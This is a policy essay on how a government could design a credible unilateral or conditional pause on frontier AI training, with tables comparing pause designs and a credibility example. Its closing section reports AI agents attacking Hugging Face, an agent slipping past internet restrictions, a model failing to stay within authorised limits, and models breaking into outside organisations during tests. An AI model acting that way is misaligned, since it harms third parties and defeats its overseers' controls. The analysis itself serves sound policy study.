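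A fixed end date also affects companies at home. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how agreements between states could end and warns that developers who expect a limit to expire will prepare for a burst of activity. If American compute kept growing about 3.5-fold a year, the rate implied by the table on the export ban, companies would have about 1.9 times as much after six months. The first training runs after the pause could therefore be much larger than the last ones before it. Finke adds that a known expiry date gives everyone with an interest in the decision a set time to lobby.

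### A slowdown in small steps

A government could also begin with a small cut in training and go further only if its rival responded, as in Osgood's strategy for the Cold War. If American companies trained at 90% of their usual pace for three months and China did nothing, the lead would shrink by only about nine days, and the government could reverse the cut at once.

Nine days is also far too short a delay for anyone to notice. Estimates of the American lead differ by months, so Beijing couldn't tell a 10% slowdown from an ordinary delay. The steps would have to be measured in something outsiders can count, such as the number of chips in a training run. Finke assumes a limit of this kind on training compute, which governments could raise in stages as conditions were met. A reciprocal slowdown would lower it in stages instead. Finke acknowledges that algorithms and training data would keep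 improving under the limit.

Small steps are also slow. Cutting training by a further tenth each quarter would take more than two years to stop it, even if China matched every step immediately. If AI starts to speed up its own development in that time, the early cuts could become irrelevant.

Amodei's three-step plan from September is also a sequence, but only the first step, placing outside evaluators inside companies, is unilateral. That step doesn't slow training, so the steps that would make a country give up its lead come only after others have agreed to take them. This makes the plan safer than Osgood's, but taking the first step is little evidence that anyone would accept a real loss.

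### A pause with a trigger

A pause can be made conditional on a country's lead over its rivals. Suppose American law halted frontier training only while the United States was more than four months ahead. If it started with a seven-month lead, it could lose at most three months of that lead before training resumed, provided the government noticed the decline in time.

The American lead is hard to measure. Estimates of it vary widely, and American companies that wanted to resume training would cite the smallest one. A Chinese company that wanted the pause to continue could keep its best model secret, and the American government would discover the real gap only later. A lead requirement is also unattractive to Beijing, because it amounts to a promise that the United States will be careful as long as it stays ahead.

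A government could instead tie the pause to danger. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes an "if-then" version for AI that automates AI research. Analysts would decide in advance which activities carry severe risks and at what level. If companies crossed that level, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff to safety research, or to serving customers with existing models. This is milder than a pause on frontier training, and IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under it than it does today. IFP regards a ban on data centres as the kind of badly reasoned measure that politicians might adopt if nobody prepares a better one.

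A danger trigger requires no slowdown until it is met, so people who disagree about how AI will develop could all accept one. Someone who thinks AI will never automate research gives up nothing by agreeing to slow down if it does. But the same disagreement returns when someone has to judge whether the trigger has been met. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests suggest faster growth in capability since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent acceleration by August 2026. A trigger based on acceleration would have been met according to Anthropic's tests but not Epoch AI's.

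A pause triggered by a threshold would also start late, when a lead of a few months might be most valuable and the temptation to move the threshold strongest. But a government that paused because its systems had crossed a published threshold could show rivals its evidence that AI is dangerous.

Deciding when the danger has passed is just as hard. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had lifted its pause after the first round would have been wrong to think the danger had passed.

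The table compares the designs for a leader seven months ahead whose rival keeps its usual pace.

| Design | Most the leader loses if nobody responds | How it resumes | What a rival can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause that lapses unless matched | Six months | Automatically | A real sacrifice, but one it can wait out |
| Cut of 10% for three months | About nine days | At once | Very little at first |
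| Pause while the lead exceeds four months | Three months | When the lead reaches four months | The leader means to stay ahead |
| Pause after a danger threshold | Nothing before the trigger, possibly the whole lead after it | When somebody judges the danger over | The leader fears the technology |

### What an easy exit costs

The trade-off between safety and credibility is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the same leader is seven months ahead. A sincere government loses half a unit for every month of lead it gives up, and an insincere one, which wants the lead in order to dominate, loses a whole unit. Either would gain 5 units if its rival believed in its restraint and relaxed. Before the pause, the rival thinks there is a 30% chance the government is sincere.

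| | Six months with no exit | Exit when the lead falls to four months |
|---|---|---|
| Lead at the end if the rival keeps training | 1 month | 4 months |
| Cost to a sincere government | 3 | 1.5 |
| Cost to an insincere government | 6 | 3 |
| Who would pay that to gain 5 | Only the sincere one | Both |
| Rival's confidence after seeing the pause | 100% | 30% |

If a pause has no exit clause, an insincere government would lose more than it could gain by pausing, so the rival can trust a government that pauses. The exit clause saves the pausing government three months of lead but removes the rival's reason to trust it. If the rival trusted a pause with an exit clause, an insincere government would gain 5 and lose only 3, so it would pause too.

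In this example, a pause has to last more than five months to be convincing, which leaves the leader less than two months ahead. A country with a longer lead would have more room to pause. A country could also make its pause convincing while giving up less of its lead, for instance by admitting inspectors, who would be more likely to expose an insincere government's secret training and wouldn't slow a sincere government.

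An agreement to limit AI could also let members leave after a delay. Finke recommends allowing states to withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. Members could therefore leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had just obtained enough chips to catch up.

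That reasoning depends on China and the NATO countries all having signed, with only much weaker states outside. In a unilateral pause, the strongest rival is outside and already has data centres. In the example, an insincere government that gave notice on the first day would lose four months, less than the 5 units it hoped to gain, so the delay is too short to deter it or make the signal reliable. A sincere government that waited until its lead had fallen to four months before giving notice would have no lead left when it could resume.

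Finke's main recommendation doesn't transfer to a unilateral pause either. It is a five-year agreement, extendable by two years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. A follower seven months behind would probably have caught up long before that organisation finished its work.

The paper's grading of possible exit conditions is more useful. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but is a poor indicator of whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety and in society's preparedness is the best indicator, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent. No condition gets the top grade for both accuracy and verifiability. Past treaties offer limited help, because none of those Finke surveys set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover early withdrawal by one member, such as the United States' 2002 exit from its missile defence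 treaty with Moscow.

### What companies have done

AI companies have tried versions of these designs on each other. Their behaviour is weak evidence of how states would act, since the companies compete for customers, are subject to the same laws and can change their policies at a board meeting.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change shows how a promise that nobody else enforces can weaken as competition tightens. Later that year, Anthropic still chose to delay pretraining its next model, so a company may stop even without such a promise.

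A less demanding commitment did draw a matching pledge. When Amodei published his three steps on 12 September, Anthropic committed itself to the first one, embedded outside evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This is the kind of reciprocity Osgood hoped for, and it came quickly. But admitting evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping a training run, and it is easier to match another company's pledge than to match what it actually does.

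OpenAI's own pauses were more disruptive. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In late September, after an agent had slipped past internet restrictions, it paused other training of its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

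No rival is known to have slowed down because OpenAI did. DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold, according to Bloomberg. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause became public, as 9to5Google reported. Anthropic did suspend some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, after its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Meta also delayed a model, citing its own safety and security concerns.

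The releases are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model released during a rival's pause finished most of its training beforehand. OpenAI also stopped to fix its own problems and didn't ask anyone to join it, so its competitors never had to decide whether to stop in return for OpenAI staying stopped. China would face that kind of choice under a conditional national pause.
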